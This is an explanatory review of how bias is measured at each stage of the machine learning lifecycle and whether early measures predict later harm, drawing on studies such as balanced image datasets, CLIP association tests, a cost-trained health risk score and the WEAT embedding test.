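# Measuring bias across the machine learning lifecycle, and whether early measures predict later harm

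## What bias means and how it is measured at each stage

A machine learning system learns patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to read X-rays, and employers to sort job applications. Bias is a measurable difference in how such a system, or the dataset behind it, represents or treats groups of people. Measurement alone cannot settle whether a difference is wrongful. For example, a model should predict breast cancer more often in women than in men, even though this means treating the two groups differently.

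Developers can measure bias in the training data, in the finished model, in the task the model is used for, and in what happens to people once the system is running. Measuring early allows them to find faults before anyone is hurt. But a developer who finds almost no bias early can rely on that result only if it predicts how the system will later affect people.

### Two kinds of harm

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use a distinction that Solon Barocas and colleagues drew two years earlier between allocational harm, the loss of a good such as a job, a loan or a medical treatment, and representational harm, a demeaning or distorted portrayal of a group. An earlier version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), gives an example in which representational harm can occur without allocational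 harm. A search engine shows advertisements about criminal records more often when someone searches for an African American name. The advertisements spread a stereotype even if no lender acts on them, and they also cause allocational harm if they lead a lender to turn an applicant down.

How well measures of representational harm predict allocational harm depends on how closely the two are linked. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. If this is generally true, a test for stereotypes should predict fairly well who later loses a job or a loan. But this is an empirical claim, and it could fail in cases like the search engine, where a stereotype leads to such a loss only if someone acts on it. A similar gap exists within representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational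 Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) separates what a system does, such as producing a demeaning sentence, from the effect that sentence has in the world.

### The lifecycle and seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag trace a loan-approval model from data collection to deployment. In data collection, a team decides whose records to gather and what to record about them: debts, income, occupation, and whether they repaid an earlier loan. Repayment is the label, the answer the model must learn to predict. The team might then split 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model, and 300 for a final test. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Evaluation scores the chosen model on the test records, and often on benchmarks, which are public datasets that let developers compare models. Someone also has to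 choose a cut-off that turns the model's score into a yes or a no. In deployment, loan officers use the result to make decisions about applicants who may not resemble the people in the original records. Those decisions shape the data that the next team collects.

Harm can enter at any of these stages. Suresh and Guttag name seven sources; the earlier version had six and lacked learning bias.

| Source | Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
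|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Data collection | The data describe the world correctly, and the world is unequal | Women held 5% of Fortune 500 chief executive posts in 2018, so a faithful image search for "CEO" shows mostly men |
| Representation bias | Data collection | The sample holds too few members of some group | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, come from the United States and 2.1% from India; a model trained on it recognises Indian bridegrooms less well |
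| Measurement bias | Data collection | A recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real thing, often more so for one group | Arrests stand in for crime, although police patrol minority communities more heavily |
| Aggregation bias | Training | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | Levels of HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes, differ across ethnic groups and between the sexes |
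| Learning bias | Training | A modelling choice widens an existing gap | Making a model more compact can cost it most accuracy on groups that are rare in the data |
| Evaluation bias | Evaluation | The benchmark does not resemble the people who will meet the system | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so poor results on them barely showed |
| Deployment bias | Deployment | People use the system for a purpose other than the intended one | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

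These are worth distinguishing because they call for different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks more often in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and marks women down. He also adds records of more women, but this doesn't help because his labels are human ratings of past candidates, and the ratings in the new records are biased in the same way.

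A formal version of the framework shows where the two cases differ. Let X and Y be the features and outcomes that the developer would ideally know for the whole target population. A sampling step *s* picks the people who enter the dataset. Two measuring steps, *r* and *t*, turn X and Y into what the dataset records, X′ and Y′. Training yields a function *f* from X′ to Y′. An evaluation step *k* scores *f* on test data, and a decision step *h* combines the model's prediction with outside information to produce the decision a person experiences. Collecting more data changes *s*, where the medical researcher's problem arose, but not *t*, where her colleague's arose.

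This chain also limits what early measurement can achieve. Counting the women in the training data can reveal a fault in *s*, but it gives no information about *t*. An error rate computed on test records will also miss a fault in *t* if the test labels were produced the same way as the training labels, because the predictions are then checked against labels with the same fault. Measuring the model alone does not cover *h*.

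### Measures for data, models and use

At the data stage, researchers measure bias mostly by counting. They calculate each group's share of the records or images. In text, they count how often words occur near each other, and find a skew if, for example, "nurse" appears beside "she" far more often than beside "he". They also compare label rates between groups, such as the shares of women and of men whom past recruiters rated as suitable.

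Researchers can measure bias in a trained model by checking which words or groups it links with each other, or by giving it a task and comparing its mistakes across groups. An error-rate gap is the difference between groups in how often the model makes a given kind of mistake. Once the system is in use, the relevant measures are how often it selects people from each group, the errors it makes on them, and what they end up receiving, such as an interview, a loan or medical treatment.

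Research has concentrated on the middle of this range. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers that set out to test AI systems against ethical principles. Of the 367 fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or its output.

### The confusion matrix

Most error measures are calculated from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts a model's yes-or-no predictions by whether they were right. A true positive (TP) is a correct yes, a false positive (FP) is a mistaken yes, a true negative (TN) is a correct no, and a false negative (FN) is a mistaken no.

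In an invented example, a lender's model judges 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Sixty applicants in group A and 40 in group B would repay a loan. "Positive" means that the model approves the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (TP) | 48 | 32 |
| Refused, would repay (FN) | 12 | 8 |
| Approved, would default (FP) | 8 | 12 |
| Refused, would default (TN) | 32 | 48 |
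| True positive rate = TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Precision = TP / (TP + FP) | 86% | 73% |
| Selection rate = (TP + FP) / everyone | 56% | 44% |

Among loan applicants who would repay, the true positive rate, also known as recall, is the share the model approves, and the false negative rate is the share it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who would default that the model approves. Precision is the share of approved applicants who would repay. The selection rate is the share of all applicants the model approves, whether or not they would repay.

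An auditor who compares true and false positive rates will find no gap between the groups. Another who compares selection rates will find a gap of 12 percentage points and a ratio between the two rates, which audit law calls the impact ratio, of 0.79. Both are correct. Suppose the lender then loosens the cut-off for group B until the model approves 56 people there too, adding 5 who repay and 7 who default. The selection gap disappears, but the true positive rate is now 92.5% in group B against 80% in group A, the false positive rate is 32% against 20%, and precision is 66% against 86%. Where groups differ in how many would repay, no useful model can equalise all these rates at once. An auditor who measures one gap accurately at an early stage can therefore still be misled about another.

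Which gap in error rates matters depends on how a positive prediction affects people. A false negative harms a loan applicant, while a false positive harms someone whom a model flags as a likely criminal. In hate speech detection, both errors cause harm. False positives censor harmless posts, which has happened to writers of African American Vernacular English, and false negatives leave abusive posts online.

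The invented example also specifies who would repay. A real lender never learns this about the people it refuses, and even recorded outcomes are often proxies for what we want to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues for separating a construct, which cannot be observed directly, from the proxy recorded in its place. COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its false positive rate is therefore calculated over people who were not arrested again, which is a different group from people who committed no further crime. Similarly, some models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needs.

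Jacobs and Wallach borrow their tests for a good measure from the social sciences. One is reliability, meaning that the measure gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. A model that scored teachers in New York by their pupils' test results gave one experienced teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Another is predictive validity, meaning that the measure predicts other things that should be related to what it measures. A bias measure needs both, and treating a clean early result as a sign that a system won't cause harm later assumes that the measure has predictive validity.

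### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Research on language systems divides bias measures into two kinds. Intrinsic measures examine the model itself, apart from any application, while extrinsic measures examine its performance or output in a particular task. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) used both kinds to study word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, arranged so that related words lie close together. Their intrinsic measure was an association test, which compares how close group words lie to other words, for example whether male words lie nearer to career words and female words nearer to family words. For the extrinsic measure, they built the embeddings into working programs and compared errors across groups. One program did coreference resolution, which means working out whom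 a pronoun refers to. Such a program might link "she" to a nurse more readily than to a farmer.

The line between intrinsic and extrinsic measures of bias was easy to draw for embeddings, because an embedding does nothing until somebody builds it into a program, but it became less clear with language models. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bias in Language Models* that because a language model predicts the next word, researchers began to measure bias in its word probabilities. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark, for instance, compares the probabilities a model gives to two versions of a sentence about alcoholics, one that places them in trailer parks and one that places them in mansions. Some researchers classed such tests as intrinsic, although predicting words is already a task.

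Then fine-tuning became common. Developers took a model pretrained on a large, general body of text and trained it further for one task. Some researchers began using "intrinsic" to mean "before fine-tuning" and "extrinsic" to mean "after fine-tuning". Under that usage, a question-answering test that had always counted as extrinsic becomes intrinsic if someone runs it before fine-tuning.

Many users today never fine-tune a model and only write prompts, which are instructions in ordinary language. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic bias within the same model, without changing its weights, the numbers set in training. The intrinsic measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to two occupations as the continuation of a text. The extrinsic measure uses the answer the model writes when a prompt asks it to choose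 between the same two occupations.

Lum and colleagues doubt that the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic bias is still very useful. One test measures the probability that a model assigns to a male or a female word after an opening such as "Sailor is". A researcher could instead have the model complete the sentence many times and count the male and female words, which with enough completions would give the same figure. Both procedures measure the same thing, even though the first looks intrinsic and the second extrinsic. This seems right, and it means that a claim such as "intrinsic bias does not predict extrinsic bias" depends for its meaning on which measures the researchers class as intrinsic and which as extrinsic.

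Where bias is measured may be shifting again as developers let models act as agents that make decisions rather than only answer questions. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four models invented hiring, lending and medical files that differed only in a name suggesting race and gender. They had predicted that a model could treat groups evenly in its answers but still treat them unevenly in its decisions. Across 7,909 decisions, the effect did not appear in the form they expected. However, the decisions were hypothetical, since each came from a single call to a model and no software carried it out.

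### What a correlation can show

Studies of whether one bias measure predicts another mostly report a correlation. Each case has an early score and a later score. The correlation coefficient is positive if cases with high early scores also tend to have high later scores, and it reaches 1 when the points fall on a straight rising line. It is near 0 when the scores have little linear relationship, and negative when high early scores tend to go with low later scores. Sivakumar and colleagues call a coefficient of 0.7 or more strong and one between 0.4 and 0.7 moderate. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation in the later score that the early score explains, so even a coefficient of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

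The meaning of a correlation between early and later bias measures depends on the cases being compared. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered their embeddings step by step to make them more or less biased, then correlated the two measures across the altered versions. Their result bears on whether lowering the early score lowers the later one. Sivakumar and colleagues computed their correlation for each model across 40 occupations, repeating the runs with five random seeds. Their result bears on whether the occupations that lean male at the start still lean male at the end, which can be true even if lowering the early score does not lower the later one, and vice versa. The correlation also does not measure changes in the size of the bias. If a prompt halved the skew of every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Nor does a correlation establish that the early bias caused the later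 one, as Sivakumar and colleagues say of their own results.

Measuring a correlation also requires cases that differ. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) applied ten extrinsic tests of occupational gender bias to ten leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Eight of the tests found bias. The other two found almost none, because the models had mostly learned to answer those tests' questions neutrally. Agreement among the eight tests' rankings of the models was no better than chance (Kendall's W = 0.07, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings).

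The tests may have disagreed because the models were too alike to rank. To check, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. Several of the tests became more internally consistent, but they still did not agree with one another, even on the six weaker models alone. It is more likely that the tests measure different things under the same name. The direction of the bias also differed, as models tended to favour women when forced to make a hiring choice but followed the usual stereotypes in free writing. With so few models, the study could have missed weak agreement between the tests, but it is unlikely to have missed strong agreement. If extrinsic tests disagree this much, an early measure that predicts one of them may well fail to predict another.

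### From test results to harm

In most of this research, "downstream" means a test task. Lum and colleagues give the example of BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which counts as extrinsic because people really do use language models to answer questions. But hardly anyone outside research asks a model to guess, from a short text, whether an unnamed girl or an unnamed boy is better at maths. Lum and colleagues call such evaluations "trick tests" and prefer tasks that people actually set, such as writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job. Those tasks are closer to real use, but finding bias in the stories is still not the same as finding harm to a person, such as a child giving up on becoming an engineer.

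A gap in error rates is likewise only a sign of possible harm, and *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) treats large differences in performance between groups this way. Rismani and colleagues use terms from safety engineering, where a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, and harm is what people experience. On this view, bias measures mostly detect hazards. Only 26.9% of the 791 measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so even deciding whether a result indicates a hazard often requires judgment.

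Rismani and colleagues also looked for papers that traced a measurement on one component of a system, such as its data or model, to a harm that users experienced, and found none. Their database search ended in August 2023 and covered computing venues, so it would have missed field studies by economists or medical researchers. Within computing, though, studies that found bias "carries over downstream" have usually shown that one test score changed with another, and have not measured whether anyone lost a job or medical treatment.

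## Data collection: gender-balanced images and a health score trained on cost

Before training a model, developers can check whether its data are balanced between groups and whether the label is a good stand-in for what they want to predict. Both checks can miss a serious fault. In one experiment, image models still linked objects and actions with gender after researchers balanced the images by gender. In American hospitals, a score that predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients ranked Black patients below White patients who were just as sick.

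### Balancing photographs by gender

In imSitu, a dataset of photographs labeled by action, women appear cooking twice as often as men. Models trained on it predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men. Researchers call this bias amplification, meaning that a model links a label with a group more strongly than its training data do. One remedy is to discard photographs until each label appears equally often with women and with men, which should leave no link to amplify.

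Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried this on imSitu and on COCO, a dataset of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. Most image models only name what is in the picture, so they needed a measure that would work on models that never predict gender. They trained a second model to guess whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from its correct labels alone, such as "plate" and "fork". The share of correct guesses is the dataset leakage. They then trained another model to guess from the image model's predictions, and its share of correct guesses is the model leakage. Because they used equal numbers of men and women, random guessing would score 50%.

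Comparing the two figures directly would be unfair, because image models make mistakes, and random mistakes hide some of the information about gender that correct labels carry. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and measured the leakage again. Amplification is the difference:

Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

Here λ_M(a) is the leakage from a model with accuracy *a*, and λ_D(a) is the leakage from correct labels degraded to the same accuracy. Accuracy is measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If Δ is above zero, the predictions carry more information about gender than the task and random error explain.

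Balancing imSitu by gender was simple because each photograph has one action. A COCO photograph can contain many objects, so discarding it to balance the genders for one object may unbalance them for another. Wang and colleagues' most balanced version of COCO had a gender ratio of at most 1.08 to 1 for any object.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
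| Training photographs | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed from degraded labels | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Gender guessed from the model's predictions | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification, in points (before rounding) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| The model's F1 score | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

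After balancing, the labels predicted a person's gender little better than chance. But the imSitu model's outputs still predicted it correctly three times out of four, and amplification rose slightly on both datasets.

On COCO, balancing reduced model leakage by seven points. Part of that fall may reflect a worse model, since it was trained on only about a quarter of the photographs. However, a milder version, which let an object appear up to twice as often with one gender as with the other, reduced model leakage by six points and the F1 score by less than two. So balancing removed some information about gender from the predictions, but it did not bring them closer to what an unbiased model of the same accuracy would produce.

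Counting men and women would also have misled anyone choosing between the two datasets. Women make up 42% of the people in the original imSitu training set and 29% in COCO's, yet amplification was twice as large on imSitu. Two datasets with different tasks can't establish a general rule, but they show that a more balanced dataset doesn't always produce a less biased model.

### Why the models still amplified gender

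Wang and colleagues think the cause is unlabelled features. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. The model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women. A developer can't balance children against gender without a label for children, and nobody could label everything in a photograph.

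Their tests with covered-up photographs fit this account. Blacking out faces in COCO reduced amplification only from 9.9 to 9.3 points. Blacking out a rectangle around each person reduced it to 5.3 points, so about half of it remained with the people hidden. The remaining cues must lie in the rest of the scene or in the size and shape of the rectangles. The rectangles also hid many of the objects the model was meant to recognise, and its F1 score fell by 12 points.

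Another possible source is pretraining. Wang and colleagues started from a standard image network already trained on ImageNet and balanced only the data they used afterwards, so the network may already have learned links between gender and scenery. Their experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of unlabelled features in COCO and imSitu.

Changing the training itself worked better. Wang and colleagues added a critic, a small network trained to predict gender from the image model's internal representation of a photograph. They trained the image model to do its task while making the critic's predictions less accurate. On the original datasets, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points for COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 for imSitu, and lowered F1 by 1.2 and 2.3 points. Combining the critic with balanced data cut amplification further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but reduced accuracy much more.

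The amplification may be overstated because the guessers received different kinds of input. Those working from correct labels received a yes or no for each object or action, while those working from predictions received the model's numerical scores. Scores carry more information, since they distinguish "almost yes" from "certainly not", while a label records both as a no. This could inflate the gap even for a model with no bias. It affects the balanced and unbalanced versions alike, though, so the finding that balancing made little difference is firmer than any single figure in the table. Leakage also does not by itself harm the people whose gender is revealed by a list of predicted objects, and the experiment did not follow anyone affected by the predictions.

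### Which dataset, and how much bias

Even if label counts are a poor guide, the choice of dataset might matter a great deal. CLIP models are useful for studying this because developers have trained many of them on different data. A CLIP model learns from captioned pictures, mostly from the internet. Training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, and pushes apart the embeddings of pictures and captions that don't belong together. Developers use the models to classify images and as parts of image generators.

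Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models, which between them used 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. They gave each model 26 association tests. Every test asks which of two groups lies closer to pleasant words or pictures and which lies closer to unpleasant ones. Some tests compare European Americans with African Americans, women with men, or young people with old people. Others involve no people at all and compare flowers with insects, or musical instruments with weapons. The result is an effect size:

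d = (mean of *s* over group X − mean of *s* over group Y) / standard deviation of *s* over both groups

For each item, *s* is its average similarity to the pleasant examples minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones. A positive *d* means that the model's association runs in the direction earlier research found in people. For gender, it means that the model associates women with pleasantness more strongly than it does men.

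The training dataset had a statistically significant effect on these scores, but architecture, model size and the number of training examples did not. Ghate and colleagues' baseline was CC12M, a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on the DFN datasets scored 0.61 higher on average than models trained on CC12M. DFN's makers used a neural network to pick the picture-caption pairs that would make a model most accurate. Models trained on any of several datasets that other teams had filtered by simpler rules also scored above the baseline, by 0.36 to 0.40.

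This is good evidence that data collection choices affect the model, but it doesn't validate any check on data, because Ghate and colleagues did not measure bias in the datasets. "Predicted by pretraining data" means that knowing which dataset a model was trained on helps predict its score. A developer with a new dataset would have no earlier scores to use. The 0.61 also pools all the tests, about a third of which compare flowers with insects or instruments with weapons, so some of the difference between datasets may have nothing to do with people.

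In the other half of the title, "Correlates with Downstream Performance", downstream performance means a model's overall score on VTAB+, a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. This score doesn't measure bias or compare performance between groups of people. The correlations were as follows.

| Association test | Correlation with task performance |
|---|---|
| Instruments and weapons | 0.71 to 0.82, depending on whether the test used pictures, text or both |
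| Flowers and insects | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| Race | 0.35 when the test used only pictures; mostly not significant otherwise |
| Gender | −0.51 with pictures of people and pleasant or unpleasant words; −0.27 with text only |
| Age | Mostly not significant |

The strongest correlations come from tests of associations that couldn't harm anyone. This is unsurprising, because a model that has learned more about the world will be better at recognising images and will probably also have learned that people like flowers more than wasps. For gender the correlation is negative, so the better models associated men with pleasantness more, relative to women. Ghate and colleagues read this as a possible new stereotype, but we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the gap between women and men reversed or just shrank.

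The practical lesson from the CLIP models is narrower than the title suggests. Filtering data purely for accuracy may strengthen some associations, so good benchmark results don't show that a model has little bias. The correlations also can't show whether a model with a high association score makes more mistakes about one group than another.

### A health score that predicted cost

Even a well-balanced dataset can record the wrong thing about people. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover roughly 200 million people a year.

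Researchers outside a company can rarely examine such a product closely, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had data on the inputs and predictions of one widely used score and on the patients' later health. The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

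One standard test of such a score is calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whatever their group:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

*R* is the score, *Y* is the outcome, and E[…] stands for the average. The result depends on what we choose as *Y*. When the outcome was cost, Black and White patients with similar scores had similar averages. Around the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

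The score predicted health poorly. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The score could predict cost well and health poorly because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same cost and score. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the spending gap is part of what the model has to predict.

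All of these patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, childcare and time off work. They also point to mistrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In a randomised trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

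A count of chronic conditions can miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor, which would most likely make the gap look too small. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

This affected which patients scored above the automatic cut-off, and only 17.7% of those who did were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

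### Changing the label

To test whether the label was the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
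|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it was trained to predict, but none was bad at finding the other two. A developer looking only at accuracy could have justified choosing any of the three labels, even though the share of Black patients almost doubled between the first and the last.

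The 26.7% is probably a better guide than the 46.5% to what a new label can achieve. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance. A real model has to predict from last year's claims, which partly reflect who received care.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. If it had instead picked the ones with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 26.9%.

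The company behind the score repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to try a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They recalculated this figure from existing records, so it doesn't count patients who got into a programme as a result. But it is strong evidence about the cause of the bias, because only the label changed, while the records, inputs and training method stayed the same.

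Changing the data therefore removed most of the bias in the health score but hardly any in the models trained on photographs. The health score's bias came from its label, and the same hospital records contained a better one. The photographs were labeled correctly, but the models used features that nobody had recorded.

### After the study

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In the letter, which named the product as Impact Pro, they called its results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. They objected to using past spending as the label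 because it appeared to favour White patients, who had had more access to care, according to the letter as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth defended the product, the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

In the Commonwealth Fund's 2023 interview *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer approved of using algorithms to direct help to patients early, but said that many of the algorithms used for this still had the same large bias. Research on how such tools affect patients has been limited. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review of the evidence, screened 11,500 publications and kept 58. Of these, 41 examined only ways to reduce bias, not how much disparity an algorithm causes.

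In the United States, more of the responsibility now falls on buyers as the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, addresses the health system leaders who decide which tools to buy. The paper includes a checklist for examining a tool before purchase and template clauses for vendor contracts. The case of the cost score suggests that buyers should ask early on exactly what a score predicts.

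### What a check on data can establish

Counting a dataset's records by group shows which groups are missing or rare, so a developer can add records of them. Developers also rebalance text before fine-tuning language models, and Amsterdam reweighted past welfare records before training a screening model. These methods all change how much each group contributes to training but leave the content of each record unchanged.

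Some developers also check that race is absent from the inputs, and the cost score passed that check too. In another medical case, leaving race out led a model to underestimate Black participants' risk of disease. Family history helps to predict that risk, but the records of it were less complete for Black patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compared models with and without race as an input. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half ranked most at risk when race was left out, and 74.4% when it was included. A count of Black participants would not have revealed the gaps in their records.

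Checking whether a label measures what it should is harder than counting how many people from each group are in the data, because it requires another measure for comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a poor stand-in for health only because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. Where a better measure exists, a fairly small sample may be enough to choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which assesses how readily a model can learn each candidate label for each group. Its developers applied it to the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, and report that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least biased label. AEquity can only choose among recorded labels, so it could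 not find a better label than cost if a hospital kept only bills.

Equal counts and good labels do not determine which patterns a model will learn. The balanced photographs had correct labels and equal numbers of men and women for each action, but the model still picked up gender from other patterns in the data. Wang and colleagues discovered this only by training the model and examining its predictions.

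## Word embeddings: association tests compared with two language tasks

The best-known intrinsic measure of bias was designed for word embeddings, the representations of words that many language programs used before today's language models. The test is quick and gives a single score, but in most settings researchers have tried, that score did not predict how a program built on the embedding would treat different groups.

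### How the association test works

An embedding algorithm goes through a large body of text and gives two words similar numbers if they tend to occur near the same other words. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used an embedding trained on about 840 billion words from the web, with 300 numbers for each word. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, each word is an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how alike two words are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

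Caliskan and her colleagues modelled their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on a test from psychology, the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they pair words. People are much quicker to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the reverse. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of speed. It needs two lists of target words, X and Y, of equal length, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. In the test for careers, X and Y are eight male and eight female names, A is eight career words and B is eight family words. The association of a single target word *w* is

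s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic is the sum of *s* over X minus the sum of *s* over Y. The effect size *d*, which most later studies report, is the difference between the two lists' means of *s*, divided by the standard deviation of *s* over both lists, as in the tests of CLIP models. (Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues print the formula for *s* with maxima where the original has means, apparently a misprint.) Here is an invented example with two words in each list.

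| | career | salary | family | wedding | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 |
| Paul | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Amy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 |
| Lisa | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 |

The test statistic is 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. The mean of *s* is 0.15 for the male names and −0.10 for the female names, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.1346, so the effect size is 0.25 / 0.1346, or about 1.86. To check whether chance could produce this result, the test reshuffles the names between X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the statistic is at least as large. Sixteen names can be arranged in 12,870 ways, but these four can be arranged in only six, one of which is the original, so this example could never be statistically significant.

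The effect size, *d*, cannot exceed 2, and the real career test's was 1.81. But *d* measures how cleanly the two lists separate rather than the distance between them. If every *s* in the table were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.86. An embedding with faint but consistent gender associations can therefore score as high as one with strong associations, which is one reason to be careful about reading the score as an amount of bias.

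### From describing text to predicting behaviour

Caliskan and her colleagues wanted to show that ordinary text carries human associations and that an algorithm can recover them. They suggested using WEAT to study the attitudes of people who can't be tested directly, such as historic populations. For this kind of work, there is good evidence that the method reflects real patterns in society. Using a closely related measure, they found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender associations of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States.

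Narayanan explained the reasoning in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of Princeton's CITP research centre. He and his colleagues used "bias" in a morally neutral sense, which covers associating flowers with pleasantness as well as racial prejudice. He advised against altering the embedding because that damages its record of what words mean. He preferred to change how a system acts on what it has learned.

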